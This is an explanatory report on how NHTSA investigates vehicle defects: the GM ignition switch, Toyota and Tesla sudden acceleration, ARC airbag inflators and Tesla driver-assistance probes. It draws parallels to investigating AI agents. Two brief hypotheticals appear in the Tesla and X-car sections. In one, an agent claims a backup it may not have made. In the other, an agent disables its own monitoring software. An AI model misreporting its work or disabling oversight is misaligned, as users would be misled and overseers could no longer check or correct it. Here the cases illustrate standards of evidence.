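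A panel of the office's managers rejected the proposal in November 2007 without recording why. Staff later told the auditors that the panel had blamed the drivers for not wearing seat belts and had thought the airbags had not deployed because the cars had left the road. The staff acknowledged that this reflected a flawed understanding of how airbags work.

The airbag investigator also argued against opening a case, because the Cobalt and Ion drew airbag complaints at about the same rate as comparable cars. The comparison was reasonable, but an average complaint rate did not rule out a defect. It would have been a stronger argument if nobody had known of a possible cause, but the crash files already pointed to a specific way the airbags could lose power.

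NHTSA's head of enforcement, who had not attended the meeting, told the office that because of the deaths the case looked like "one we want to jump on". The screener who had written the proposal was assigned to watch for new cases but left NHTSA in 2008, and the division chief did not reassign the task.

The office had more chances to catch the defect after that. In April 2009 the same division chief asked NHTSA's crash team to examine another Cobalt crash. The crash was fatal, the airbags had not opened, and the key was again in "accessory". Two employees read the findings in February 2010, but neither reported them. One said that screening was not his job. The other didn't remember reading them, but said he would have noted only problems in his own area of engines, power trains and speed control. That year a screener considered reviving the 2007 proposal, but dropped the idea when the airbag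 investigator found that the rate of complaints was falling.

The auditors found similar lapses in the office's handling of other cases. In 2013 the office declined to investigate 32 of 56 proposals about cars and other light vehicles, and recorded no justification for 18 of them. It listed declined proposals as "monitored" but did not track who was monitoring them, and half of the advanced screeners considered such proposals dead.

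Managers also disagreed about how much evidence they needed to propose an investigation. NHTSA's lawyers said the agency could force a recall if it showed that a problem was severe and either frequent or traceable to a root cause. The chief of the screening division wanted all three before he would propose an investigation, while the director of the office didn't think a root cause was necessary. A root cause is hard for screeners to establish at that stage, because the manufacturer usually has the best evidence of it, and the office generally did not compel companies to hand over information until it had opened an investigation.

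Screeners responded by trying to investigate defects themselves. One could not smell any exhaust fumes in a vehicle, but carbon monoxide has no smell, and investigators later measured enough of it in that vehicle to cause headaches and nausea.

About 70 per cent of the investigations from 2011 and 2012 led to recalls. A rate that high can reflect good judgement, or it can mean that an office investigates only the cases most likely to end in a recall. One division chief worried that repeated investigations without recalls would damage the office's credibility with manufacturers. In 2013 the office declined to investigate headlamp failures, despite about 400 complaints, partly because it doubted that a recall would follow.

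The Center for Auto Safety argued that NHTSA could have acted without connecting the switch to the airbags. A court had already accepted, in a case about carburettors, that stalling was a safety defect, and the agency had hundreds of complaints. The argument is persuasive, since a car that stalls in moving traffic is dangerous even if its airbags work. A formal investigation of the stalling would also have let NHTSA demand GM's internal files, which connected the switch to the airbags. A supplier had told GM as early as 2009 that the Cobalt's airbags would not work unless the key was in "run", according to a statement NHTSA (2014) issued after investigating the company.

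The auditors did not examine whether GM had told NHTSA everything it should have. In a May 2014 consent order announced by the U.S. Department of Transportation, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect in time. The maximum penalty for a related series of violations was then $35 million. GM's failure does not excuse NHTSA for overlooking the trooper's report, which GM had sent it seven years earlier.

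### What NHTSA changed

NHTSA accepted all 17 of the auditors' recommendations. It had already published an internal review of its mistakes and appointed three outside experts to advise it for a year, as Automotive Fleet's *Safety Team to Help NHTSA Improve Defect Probes* (2015) reported. By November 2016 the inspector general had closed 12 of the recommendations, according to his letter to the Senate, which NHTSA posted online.

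Several of the changes addressed specific failures in the GM case. If a screener leaves while monitoring an issue, the division chief must now reassign it. If investigators have not decided within six weeks whether to open a case, the issue automatically goes on the agenda of the next panel meeting. Owners can now attach up to five documents to a complaint. The risk matrix, also from this period, was a response to the managers' disagreement about evidence.

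The reorganisation may have mattered more than any single rule. Before 2016 the investigative divisions specialised in vehicle systems, so a fault that stopped the engine and disabled the airbags could be missed because no one division handled both. The divisions now specialise by manufacturer, so reports of a Cobalt stalling and of a Cobalt's airbags failing would go to the same one. The inspector general's 2023 audit describes the change as part of a wider reform of how the office finds defects.

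NHTSA made less progress with the statistics. The auditors had asked it to determine which test scores were high enough to indicate a possible defect. The agency concluded that its early warning data could not support such a standard, and in November 2016 the inspector general was still asking it to explain why. If NHTSA was right, better tests would not have been enough, because the problem was the data manufacturers supplied.

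New procedures also did little good when staff ignored them, as the office's response to an earlier audit had shown. In 2011 the inspector general, Calvin Scovel, made ten recommendations, including one that the panel record why it declined a proposal. NHTSA responded by keeping minutes and marking each declined proposal with one of two stock phrases, "minimal hazard indicated" or "no actionable trend indicated". Scovel accepted this in 2012. In his Senate testimony, *Identifying and Investigating Vehicle Safety Defects* (Scovel, 2014), he cautioned that the effects of the new procedures were unknown and depended on whether staff used them.

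The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Additional Efforts Are Needed* (2016) found that NHTSA's defects office had properly carried out only three of the ten recommendations. It applied its measures for six others inconsistently. For example, investigators were supposed to complete an evidence checklist for each case, but auditors found one in only four of 36 preliminary evaluations and in none of six engineering analyses. For the remaining recommendation, the office had written a training plan but hadn't put it into effect.

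The 2023 audit found similar lapses under the procedures introduced after the GM case. Some investigators kept their analyses on personal computer drives, and one recorded meetings with manufacturers only in handwritten notes. Other staff could not see this material, and the auditors warned that files on a personal drive could be lost when an employee left.

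## Sudden acceleration at Toyota and Tesla, where complaints and vehicle data disagreed

Owners of GM's cars described one fault in several ways, and NHTSA failed to connect their complaints. In sudden acceleration cases, owners describe much the same event, where the car surges forward and won't stop, but the cause might be a floor mat that traps the pedal, a pedal that sticks, a fault in the electronics, or a driver who presses the accelerator instead of the brake. Investigators have to separate these causes before they can treat a count of complaints as evidence of a common fault.

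Driver error is particularly hard to recognise from a complaint. A driver who presses the accelerator by mistake usually believes it is the brake, and may press harder as the car speeds up. Both this driver and one whose car really did fail will sincerely report that the car accelerated while they were braking.

### Toyota's floor mats and pedals

On 28 August 2009 Mark Saylor, an off-duty California Highway Patrol officer, was driving three members of his family near San Diego in a Toyota-made Lexus ES 350 that a dealer had lent him. A passenger phoned emergency services to say that the accelerator was stuck, and the car crashed at high speed, killing all four people. Investigators found that the car had a rubber floor mat designed for a different Lexus model, and that the mat had probably trapped the pedal. Another customer had borrowed the same car days earlier and told the dealer about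 the same problem.

Toyota had already recalled 55,000 floor mats in 2007, after an NHTSA investigation. After the Saylor crash, it recalled about 3.8 million vehicles because mats could trap the accelerator pedal. In January 2010, it recalled about 2.3 million vehicles because the pedal itself could stick. At least some of the complaints therefore had a mechanical cause that Toyota could fix.

Critics suspected an electronic cause too. In the early 2000s Toyota had begun to replace the cable between the pedal and the throttle with sensors and a computer. The *Los Angeles Times* and the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies pointed out that complaints about several models rose after the change. Publicity in 2009 cannot explain a rise that began years earlier, although previous news stories may have contributed. NHTSA had looked into sudden acceleration in Toyotas several times since 2003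 and closed most of the cases without finding a defect.

After the Saylor crash, the recalls and congressional hearings, complaints increased very quickly. In mid-February 2010, NHTSA's files contained allegations of 34 deaths from sudden acceleration in Toyotas since 2000. By late May the total was 89. Most of the additional deaths had happened in earlier years, and families or lawyers were only then reporting them. In its 2011 report, NHTSA concluded that publicity was the main reason for the timing and volume of the complaints.

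Publicity may prompt people who experienced a genuine failure to report it late, as it did with Firestone tyres. It also gives people a ready explanation for a crash they do not understand, so investigators can't tell from the size of a surge how many reports describe a defect. They can use the dates of the incidents to check whether crashes became more common or people only became more likely to report them. Complaints about an AI agent could surge in the same way after one widely shared post.

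### The search for an electronic fault

In 2010 NHTSA asked engineers at NASA, the US space agency, to look for a fault in Toyota's electronic throttle. They examined the circuits and analysed more than 280,000 lines of software. Engineers also exposed cars to electromagnetic radiation to see whether interference could open the throttle. NHTSA tested the mechanical parts and inspected crashed vehicles, some of which had an event recorder. In preliminary results from August 2010, the recorders showed no braking in 35 of 58 cases.

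The two agencies published their findings in February 2011. NASA found no electronic fault that could produce the large throttle openings drivers described. It did find that a particular combination of two faults in the pedal sensors could open the throttle, but it found no sign in the repair records that this was happening on the road. In one pedal from a car whose owner had complained, the engineers found a tin whisker, a hair-thin growth of metal that can cause a short circuit. NASA cautioned that failing to find proof of an electronic cause did not rule one out.

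A jury in Oklahoma heard a different view of the same technology in October 2013. In 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Toyota Camry had sped off an exit road and crashed, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed to a long skid mark as evidence that Bookout had tried to stop. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had spent many months with Toyota's source code, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop the task that controlled the throttle while the rest of the computer kept running. He said the throttle could then stay open, and the car's safeguards would not always catch the failure. He also testified that NASA had wrongly believed the car's main memory was protected against such errors.

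The jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages. Barr's evidence showed a way the throttle could fail, and it weakened the reassurance from NASA's study. It did not show that the failure had happened in Bookout's car, because such a software fault may leave no trace once the computer restarts. It also could not show how many, if any, of the thousands of other complaints had this cause.

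In March 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to settle a criminal investigation by the US Department of Justice. The company admitted that it had misled the public about floor mats and sticking pedals. In 2009 it had assured the public that its floor mat recall dealt with the root cause, though it knew that models outside the recall had similar risks and that some pedals stuck for another reason. Prosecutors charged Toyota with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charge if the company kept to the settlement. The case did not concern the electronics, so it doesn't support Barr's theory, but it gives outsiders a reason not to rely only on a manufacturer's statements when the manufacturer also supplies the data.

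### The first Tesla petition

Anyone can petition NHTSA to investigate a suspected defect. The agency reviews the evidence, but it may also consider its resources, priorities and chances of winning in court, so a denial does not prove that a vehicle is free of defects. Three people petitioned the agency about sudden acceleration in Teslas, and it denied all three petitions.

| Petitioner | Alleged cause | Vehicles | Denied |
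|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Sparks, 2019 | Not identified | About 662,000 | January 2021 |
| Costas Lakafossis, 2023 | Controls that make it easier to press the wrong pedal | All Teslas made since 2013 | March 2026 |
| Ronald Belt, 2023 | Electrical fault that creates a false pedal reading | About 2.2 million | December 2026 |

Fox Business' *NHTSA clears Tesla of unintended acceleration claims* reported that Sparks, an investor, held a short position in Tesla's stock, so he would profit if the price fell. That was a reason to check his evidence carefully, but the complaints he gathered came from other people. He mainly argued that the number of complaints meant the cars must have a systemic fault.

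The dates of those complaints suggest that attention affected the count here too. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), Sparks had cited 110 incidents in a September 2019 letter. The agency opened its review on 13 January 2020, and by 21 February Sparks had found 70 more in complaints filed since the review opened. The number of Teslas on the road can't have grown nearly as much in under six weeks. His eventual total was 232 complaints, 203 of which reported a crash.

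Investigators added 14 crashes that Sparks had not listed, for a total of 217, and set aside six as unrelated to sudden acceleration. The other 211 all happened where a driver would expect to brake, and 86 per cent happened in car parks, driveways and similar places. A random electronic fault should also have caused some crashes on open roads. But a fault that depended on electrical load might be more likely during parking, since turning the wheel at low speed takes a lot of power.

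The investigators had data from the car's event recorder, its more detailed log, a video, or some combination of these for 118 crashes. The driver's accelerator reading reached at least 85 per cent in 97 per cent of the sudden acceleration crashes they reviewed. In 90 per cent there was no braking, and in the rest it began less than a second before impact. NHTSA concluded that the drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The cars had responded to the recorded pedal inputs as Tesla intended.

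About 51 per cent of the crashes occurred in the driver's first six months with the car. Unfamiliarity with the pedals would explain this, but so might Tesla's rapid sales, which meant that many owners were new. NHTSA did not give the share of all Tesla driving done by people in their first six months, so the figure is weaker evidence for unfamiliarity than it looks.

Investigators also asked for the service histories of 204 of the cars. Only two had a diagnosed fault in the accelerator, motor control or braking systems. One had lost power instead of accelerating, and the driver's foot had apparently damaged the other's pedal during the crash.

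### How a log can settle a complaint

One of the 2019 complaints came from a Model 3 driver who had hit the stone front of her house. She said she had stopped and was waiting for the garage door to open fully when the car accelerated. Video from the front camera showed that the car never stopped moving and that the garage doors stayed closed. In the log, the accelerator reading rose from zero to 88 per cent in about a second as the car turned into the drive. It returned to zero shortly before impact, and the driver then braked. She may well have been honest, but the video showed, independently of the pedal sensor, that she had misremembered the approach.

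In another case, the owner of a Model S said that it had driven itself down his driveway three times after he parked it and got out. Sparks presented this as a case that pedal error could not explain. The driveway was covered in fresh snow, and the log showed that the car was off, with no power going to the motors. Investigators concluded that the car had probably slid, meaning that the owner had seen real movement but attributed it to the wrong cause.

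The Model 3 crash also shows that investigators need to check the recorder itself. Tesla's software for reading Model 3 event recorders had reversed the sign of the forward acceleration data, so the report showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up. The error was detectable because the same report showed the car's speed rising. Tesla confirmed the error and said it had fixed the software. The event recorder had also missed the driver's late braking, which the log had captured. NHTSA found no other crash with that discrepancy, and Tesla said it could not investigate it without the original report.

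Ronald Belt, who later filed the third petition, had based a theory on the reversed data. In a 2020 paper, he argued that a faulty brake light switch could make the brake pedal act like an accelerator, and that this caused more than 70 per cent of sudden acceleration in Teslas. NHTSA rejected the theory because the switch had worked and the car had not slowed when he thought it had.

Belt proposed an earlier theory in 2018, based on even weaker data. A Tesla engineer described a log to a driver over the telephone, the driver relayed the description to Belt, and Belt drew a graph from it. He concluded that no foot could have moved the pedal so abruptly. But the log stored the pedal's position only once a second, too rarely to show how abruptly it moved.

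### When a log might record a false input

Belt's third theory was harder for NHTSA to dismiss with the same records. In *Tesla Model 3 Susceptibility to Sudden Unintended Acceleration* (2023), Belt argued that a fault could raise the accelerator reading in both the log and the event recorder while the driver's foot was off the pedal. He relied on work by Damien Maguire, an Irish engineer who had taken apart and measured the Model 3's inverter, which controls power to the motor.

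The Model 3 has two pedal sensors so that its computer can detect a fault in one. The drive unit converts the voltage from each sensor into a number. A separate processor checks the two signals and can cut power to the motor if they are inconsistent or if the motor's output doesn't match the pedal input. According to Belt, however, one component on the inverter board supplies regulated voltage to both the main processor and the pedal sensors. InsideEVs' *NHTSA Investigating Tesla Unintended Acceleration Once Again* summarised the alleged fault as a disturbance in the car's 12-volt electrical system, which an accessory could trigger by suddenly drawing more power. The car's diagnostics would not identify it as a fault.

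If that happened, the sensors could agree with each other and both be wrong. The log and the event recorder would also agree, because both receive the pedal data from the drive unit, according to NHTSA's 2021 description of the system. Agreement between the two records can rule out a mistake in storing the data, but not a fault that occurs before the data reaches them.

In 2021 NHTSA had argued that the recorded value was the pedal's physical position, because the sensors had independent power and ground connections and only an external force, such as a foot, could move the pedal. This is a good argument if Tesla's design works as described, but Belt disputed that description, so more records of high pedal readings could not show whether he was right. Engineers would have to reproduce the voltage disturbance on a working inverter and see whether the reading rose, or find independent evidence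 of what the driver's foot did, such as video from a camera pointed at the pedals.

The braking data provides a partial check on the fault Belt describes. Teslas have hydraulic brakes that work independently of the motor, and their software limits or cuts motor power if the driver presses both pedals, so a false accelerator reading would not stop the brakes from working. If a driver insists they were braking and the car recorded no braking, that fault alone can't explain the crash. But almost all the crashes in the 2021 review happened within three seconds of the alleged surge, and a surprised driver might need more than a second to react. In those cases, a lack of braking is weaker evidence that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal.

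Developers who investigate complaints about AI agents will face a similar difficulty. Suppose an agent tells its user that it backed up a folder before deleting it. The transcript shows that the agent said this, but not that the backup exists. A command log kept by separate software would be better evidence, and the backup itself would be better still.

### The 2026 decisions

NHTSA (2023) opened its review of Belt's petition in June 2023 with an estimate of 1.8 million vehicles. The estimate was 2.2 million when the agency closed the case on 4 December 2026. Claims Journal's *Recall of 2.2 Million Tesla Vehicles Over Acceleration Claims Rejected* (2026) reported the agency's conclusion that driver error probably caused the incidents.

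*NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition* (Lee-Jones, 2026) reported that the agency considered material Belt had sent up to mid-2025, owners' complaints, and information it had requested from Tesla. The agency found no grounds for linking Belt's proposed fault to the incidents it had reviewed, which is a narrower conclusion than finding the fault physically impossible.

A Chinese article on 凤凰网, *查了三年半 还是认为是驾驶员操作失误！美国驳回220万辆特斯拉召回申请* (2026), put the number of incidents at 23, all in manually driven cars. A user uploaded the article to the site, so the figure is less reliable than the counts NHTSA published in 2021. Neither this article nor the other two news reports gave the pedal and brake readings for those incidents.

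If the number is right, it limits what the review could rule out. Suppose a hidden fault causes a fraction *p* of sudden acceleration crashes, and investigators examine a random sample of *n* crashes and always recognise the fault. The chance that they find no cases of it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 23 crashes, this chance is below 5 per cent only if *p* is more than about one in eight. With roughly as many crashes as NHTSA had data for in 2021, *p* need only be more than about one in 40. The 2021 review was therefore much better able to exclude a fault that caused a small share of the crashes, provided the logs could reveal it. A larger sample of pedal readings would not help investigators detect the fault that Belt describes.

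Belt's record makes his latest theory less credible. He had now blamed three different parts of the car in five years, and NHTSA had shown that he based the first two theories on wrong data. Most of the Tesla evidence is consistent with drivers pressing the wrong pedal, and a rare electrical fault would not explain most of those crashes. Even so, his objection to the logs is sound and does not depend on his credibility.

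In his petition, Lakafossis instead accepted that drivers were pressing the wrong pedal. He argued that Tesla's controls made the mistake more likely, partly because drivers can do much of their slowing down by easing off the accelerator. Investigators could not use the logs to refute this, because the readings would be the same whether or not the controls contributed to the mistake. They would need to compare how often people mix up the pedals in Teslas and in other cars, adjusting for the drivers' experience and how they use their cars. NHTSA denied the petition in March 2026 because, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation, the conditions he described did not indicate a safety defect.

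Tesla had already tried to make such mistakes less dangerous with software that could detect a likely pedal mix-up and cut power to the motor. In 2021 NHTSA found that this software had activated in about 13 per cent of the sudden acceleration crashes with log data. Tesla had designed the original version for cars travelling straight towards an obstacle, but in most of the crashes the driver was turning the wheel.

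## Forcing a recall when the manufacturer refuses

NHTSA denied the Tesla petitions because it saw no grounds for blaming the cars. The agency can order a recall when it thinks a product is defective and the manufacturer refuses to recall it, but it hardly ever does. Its order of 29 April 2026 was the first in decades, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *NHTSA Issues the First Defect Recall Order in Decades*. That order covered replacement airbag inflators that had killed ten drivers. Since 2015, NHTSA has also been investigating a much larger group of inflators designed by the Tennessee company ARC Automotive. That dispute shows how hard it is to force a recall when failures are severe but very rare.

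### From a letter to a lawsuit

NHTSA starts by sending the manufacturer a recall request letter, which explains why the agency believes there is a defect. The letter has no legal force. If the manufacturer refuses, NHTSA can issue an initial decision that the product is defective. It must publish the decision in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and give the manufacturer the information behind it. The manufacturer and anyone else can then respond in writing, at a public meeting, or both. The head of the agency can make a final decision and order a recall only after considering the responses.

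If the company ignores the order, the Department of Justice has to take it to court and prove that the product has a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. The Safety Act doesn't specify how many failures amount to a defect or when a risk becomes unreasonable, so judges had to work that out, mostly in cases against General Motors.

### Wheels, steering arms and brakes

In 1968 NHTSA's predecessor began asking GM about reports of broken wheels on its trucks. GM agreed that the number of failures was significant but blamed the owners, according to the 1974 trial ruling in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the ruling on appeal by the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), set out the basic test for a defect. A part is defective if a significant number have failed in ordinary use.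 That number must be more than trivial but need not be a large share of the total. Failures from misuse that the manufacturer could have foreseen count, but failures from ordinary ageing and wear do not, because parts such as light bulbs and brake pads are not expected to last forever.

The court also held that the government does not have to identify an engineering cause, because the part's record in use can be enough to establish a defect. This matters for an agency that works from complaints, which describe what a vehicle did but rarely explain why.

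Two years later, in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*, the D.C. Circuit considered when a risk is unreasonable. The case concerned pitman arms, which are part of the steering linkage. The parties did not seriously dispute that the arms were defective, but the trial judge had found for GM. The majority ruled that the government should have won without a trial. They reasoned that if a defect makes a vital component fail, the risk is unreasonable on its face. One judge agreed that the judgment for GM should be overturned but would have ordered a new trial.

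In another 1977 case, about carburettors that could cause engine fires, the D.C. Circuit said courts should apply common sense to the word "unreasonable". Even a negligible number of expected fires could be too many, and GM could not defend itself by predicting that the number would fall. Under these rulings, the government needs fewer failures to win when each failure is more dangerous.

Complaints were much less useful in a case about GM's X-cars, a family of compact cars from the 1980 model year. The government alleged that their rear wheels locked too early during braking, making the cars skid. In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the trial court accepted that a significant number of failures would create a presumption that the whole class of vehicles was defective, which GM would then have to rebut. But the failures had to result from the alleged defect. The government lost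 at trial and again on appeal in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988).

A wheel that breaks apart in normal driving has plainly failed, but any car can skid if the road is wet, the tyres are worn or the driver brakes too hard. X-car owners could reliably report that they had skidded. They usually couldn't tell whether the wheels had locked too soon, so their complaints did not establish that the brakes were to blame. To prove an allegation like this, the government had to show that the X-cars were worse than comparable cars, and it failed to persuade the courts that they were.

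Complaints of sudden acceleration have the same weakness, because a driver in any car can press the wrong pedal. Many complaints about AI agents would probably have it too. All agents make mistakes, so a few reports that one edited the wrong file would not show that the agent was defective. An agent that disabled its own monitoring software would be more like the broken wheel, since no normal use should produce that result.

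### Seven ruptures among 51 million inflators

When a car crashes, the inflator fills the airbag with gas. In the ARC design, the gas can leave through only one hole. The factories friction-weld the inflator's parts by spinning one against another, which leaves bits of waste metal called weld flash. If flash or other debris blocks the hole, pressure builds up until the inflator bursts and throws metal at the driver or passenger.

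The first known rupture of an ARC inflator in the United States happened in Ohio in January 2009. NHTSA learned of it from a complaint dated December 2014, almost six years later. The agency opened an investigation in July 2015, after learning of a second rupture, and deepened it the following year when an ARC inflator killed a driver in Canada.

On 27 April 2023 NHTSA asked ARC for a recall. Bloomberg reported that the request covered 67 million parts and that ARC doubted NHTSA's power to compel a recall. ARC replied that the US ruptures were random "one-off" anomalies, and that carmakers had already dealt with them by recalling the production batches involved. NHTSA issued an initial decision in September and held a public meeting in October. The speakers included the son of a Michigan woman who died when her Chevrolet's inflator ruptured in 2021; he had been at the scene of the crash.

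Under the Safety Act, a defect in a car's original parts counts as a defect in the car, so carmakers would have had to do most of the repairs. Several opposed the recall alongside ARC. NHTSA answered their objections in a supplemental decision in the Federal Register (2024). By then it put the total at about 51 million inflators in 49 million vehicles from 13 carmakers. It had confirmed seven ruptures on US roads, which killed one person and injured at least seven. Four more ruptures had happened abroad.

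ARC argued that seven ruptures were too few, given how many inflators it had made. NHTSA replied that an inflator can rupture only when the airbag deploys, and that most of these airbags had never deployed. The agency had to estimate the number of deployments, and roughly halved its estimate between the two decisions.

| What the ruptures are divided by | Number | Rupture rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the inflators | about 51 million | 1 in 7.3 million |
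| Deployments, 2023 estimate | 2.6 million | 1 in 371,429 |
| Deployments, 2024 estimate | 1,349,802 | 1 in 192,829 |

NHTSA and ARC count the same seven ruptures, but NHTSA's choice of denominator makes its rate almost 38 times higher. ARC's rate is low largely because most cars never have a crash that sets off the airbag, so NHTSA's denominator is better for judging the inflators. A developer would have a similar choice with an agent that sometimes deletes the wrong files. If the developer divided the incidents by all sessions, the total would include many sessions in which the agent had no opportunity to delete anything.

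Even the better rate is uncertain. If ruptures follow a Poisson distribution, seven cases are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 94,000 to 1 in 480,000 deployments.

Testing is also very unlikely to find a fault this rare. Manufacturers had taken 918 inflators from salvage yards and set them off, and none ruptured. Some argued that this showed there was no defect. But at NHTSA's estimated rate, the chance of any rupture in 918 deployments was about 1 in 210. They would have needed to test around 578,000 inflators for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. NHTSA itself objected that nearly all the tested inflators dated from 2001 to 2004, and that seven of them contained debris near the hole.

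### Why a fixed threshold doesn't settle the ARC case

Suppose that another 500,000 of these airbags deploy before the cars are scrapped. At NHTSA's estimated rate, we would expect two or three to rupture, with about a 7 per cent chance that none would. To prevent those ruptures, the companies might have to replace tens of millions of inflators. For any one driver, the airbag is still far more likely to help than to harm.

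On the other hand, a rupture can kill someone in a crash they would otherwise have walked away from. Drivers get no warning, and mechanics can't tell which inflators will burst. If regulators set the threshold for a recall high enough to excuse ARC's inflators, they would be excusing a product that is certain to contain some lethal units. But lowering it enough to cover them might force enormous recalls over a handful of incidents, some of which could have unrelated causes.

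NHTSA answered that the law does not require such a threshold, citing the carburettor ruling that even a negligible number of failures can be too many if they are dangerous enough. When commenters complained that the agency had not followed its own risk matrix, it replied that the matrix helps staff decide what to investigate and does not determine what companies must recall. Some commenters also wanted NHTSA to weigh the cost of the recall. The wheels decision had mentioned balancing safety against cost, but NHTSA argued that this applied to parts that wear out, and that inflators are not designed to wear out.

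NHTSA also compared ARC with other manufacturers. Excluding Takata's inflators, which were already under recall, it found only one comparable rupture on US roads, and the carmaker in that case had recalled entire models. This supports the claim that ARC's inflators were unusually dangerous, but NHTSA compared only the number of ruptures and gave no rate per deployment for the other manufacturers.

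The weakest part of NHTSA's case was its claim that all 51 million inflators shared a fault. Most of the seven ruptures appear to have been caused by excess pressure, probably from a blocked hole. In the 2017 rupture of a Chevrolet Malibu's inflator, the weld seems to have failed. NHTSA attributed both kinds of failure to friction welding, which every factory had used. That link is reasonable but broad, since some factories could have used the process more carefully than others.

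The seven ruptures are too few to show whether some factories' inflators are safer than others. All seven inflators came from two of ARC's factories, in Knoxville, Tennessee, and Reynosa, Mexico. None came from Delphi, another company, which had made about 11 million of the 51 million under licence. But if every inflator had the same chance of rupturing on the road, there would still be about an 18 per cent chance that none of the seven came from Delphi.

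Other evidence suggested a wider problem. ARC had reported 34 ruptures during factory tests, and at least 23 showed the same signs of excess pressure or weak welds. In 2017 ARC began installing automated cameras on its production lines to look for debris inside new inflators, and by March 2023 it had rejected 195,166 inflators. NHTSA knew of no inflator that had passed this inspection and later ruptured on the road. In a 2020 patent application, ARC described the two simultaneous welds in some existing designs as "problematic", though inventors have a reason to criticise older designs.

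In December 2024 NHTSA backed down after reading comments about manufacturing differences between plants, as Claims Journal's *US Backs Off Effort to Recall About 50 Million Air Bag Parts* (2024) reported. The agency decided it needed to investigate further and would send more questions to ARC, the carmakers and the companies that assemble airbag modules, according to Fortune (2024). It also said it might invite comments again before considering a final decision. NHTSA does not appear to have announced any major step since. If Sidley is right about the April 2026 order, ARC had not received an order by that date, three years after the recall request.

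### An order with nobody to carry it out

The April 2026 order took far less time. It concerned inflators marked "DTN60DB", which repairers had mostly installed in used cars after an earlier crash. An owner's complaint reached NHTSA in June 2023, five days after one of these inflators killed a driver in Florida. The agency opened an engineering analysis in October 2025 and issued its initial decision on 2 April 2026. NHTSA (2026) gave the public until 17 April to respond. It ordered the recall 27 days after the initial decision.

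By then the agency knew of 12 ruptures, which had killed ten drivers and severely injured two. It could not calculate a rupture rate because unknown importers had brought the inflators in, probably illegally, and nobody knew how many there were. NHTSA's *Final Decision That Certain Frontal Driver Air Bag Inflators Contain a Safety Defect* notes that every inflator of this type known to have been in a crash had ruptured. People would have had little reason to report one that worked, so this is less conclusive than it sounds. Still, ten deaths from a part meant to save lives made this a much easier case than ARC's.

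The marking suggests the name of a Chinese company, Jilin Province Detiannuo Safety Technology, which said the inflators might be counterfeit. NHTSA decided it did not need to know who had made them. It ordered any manufacturer or importer to recall them and banned everyone from selling them. The ban took effect immediately, but the recall depended on a company coming forward. *The U.S. Government Still Has No Idea Who's Making Deadly Aftermarket Airbags* (Chemello, 2026) reported that the government still had not identified the maker in July.

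An eleventh driver died in late August, in a Chevrolet Equinox in Dallas, according to Daily Voice's *11 Killed By Banned Air Bag Inflators, Feds Say* (2026). Until then, all the known ruptures had been in Chevrolet Malibus and Hyundai Sonatas. News 12's *Deadly replacement air bags may not show up in VIN recall searches* (2026) reported NHTSA's warning that the usual recall search, by vehicle identification number, might not reveal the inflators. Carmakers have no record of parts that repair shops install after a car leaves the factory.

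### Why companies usually recall without an order

Many of the nearly 800 recalls for vehicle safety defects in 2023 were for fairly minor faults, such as sun visors that could come loose. Most recalls are also much smaller than the one NHTSA wanted from ARC. After the factory tests revealed problems with ARC's inflators, BMW recalled 36 vehicles and Ford recalled 650. Spending years arguing with a regulator over recalls of that size would make little sense.

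A company that refuses a recall has to keep answering investigators' questions. During the ARC investigation, NHTSA sent information requests in at least five different years. It also ordered ARC to report ruptures in its factory tests, and later used those reports as evidence against the company. Other orders required all makers of vehicles and inflators to report suspected ruptures on the road, which gave NHTSA the data to compare ARC with its competitors. A carmaker cannot easily predict what investigators will find in its files. They may find a different defect, or proof that managers knew about the first one.

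Such proof can expose a company to civil penalties for reporting a defect late. Companies can't safely delay by saying they are still looking for the cause. In its 2014 settlement over the ignition switch, GM agreed not to put off recall decisions for that reason, and Daimler Trucks accepted a similar principle in 2020. A recall request letter makes delay riskier, because the company can no longer claim that it hadn't heard about the problem. But the maximum civil penalty in GM's case was $35 million, which a large carmaker could easily afford, so fines alone probably don't explain why so few companies refuse.

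Bad publicity may well cost the manufacturer more. NHTSA posts its recall request letters online, along with much of the evidence from its investigations, where car buyers and lawyers for injured people can read them. Firestone announced its tyre recall five days after NHTSA suggested one, while television and newspapers were covering the deaths. ARC sells to other companies, not drivers, so bad publicity probably affects it less directly.

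These pressures work best when a recall costs less than a long dispute. For ARC and the carmakers, replacing the inflators in 49 million vehicles might have cost far more than any fine. They also knew the government would have to prove its case in court if they disobeyed an order. NHTSA's bargaining power is therefore weakest in the largest cases, unless the evidence is strong enough that the company expects to lose.

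## Tesla's driving software, where the alleged defect is a behaviour

An engineer can cut open an airbag inflator to look for a blocked hole or a bad weld, but driving software has no such part to examine. When a Tesla drives through a red light, every camera and circuit may be working properly, and Tesla may have replaced the software by the time investigators ask about it. Investigators of AI agents face both problems, so NHTSA's Tesla cases are the closest precedent among vehicle defect investigations.

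Tesla has two main driver assistance systems. Autopilot steers within a lane and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead. Full Self-Driving (FSD) can also change lanes, make turns and respond to traffic lights. Tesla describes both as Level 2 systems, which means the driver must watch the road at all times and remains responsible for what the car does.

| Investigation | What prompted it | Vehicles | Status in late 2026 |
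|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and driver attention, August 2021 | Crashes into emergency vehicles | 2,031,220 | Recall in December 2023 |
| Unexpected braking, February 2022 | Complaints | 416,000, later 695,000 | Closed in June 2026 without a recall |
| Autopilot recall remedy, April 2024 | Crashes after the recall and NHTSA's own tests | 2,031,220 | Apparently open |
| FSD in reduced visibility, October 2024 | Mandatory crash reports | 2,410,002, later 3,203,754 | Engineering analysis, apparently open |
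| Moving a car by phone, January 2025 | Complaints and media reports | 2,585,000 | Closed in April 2026 after software updates |
| FSD and traffic violations, October 2025 | Complaints, mandatory crash reports and media reports | 2,882,566 | Preliminary evaluation, apparently open |
| Robotaxis in school zones, October 2026 | Petition | About 1,000 | Petition under review |
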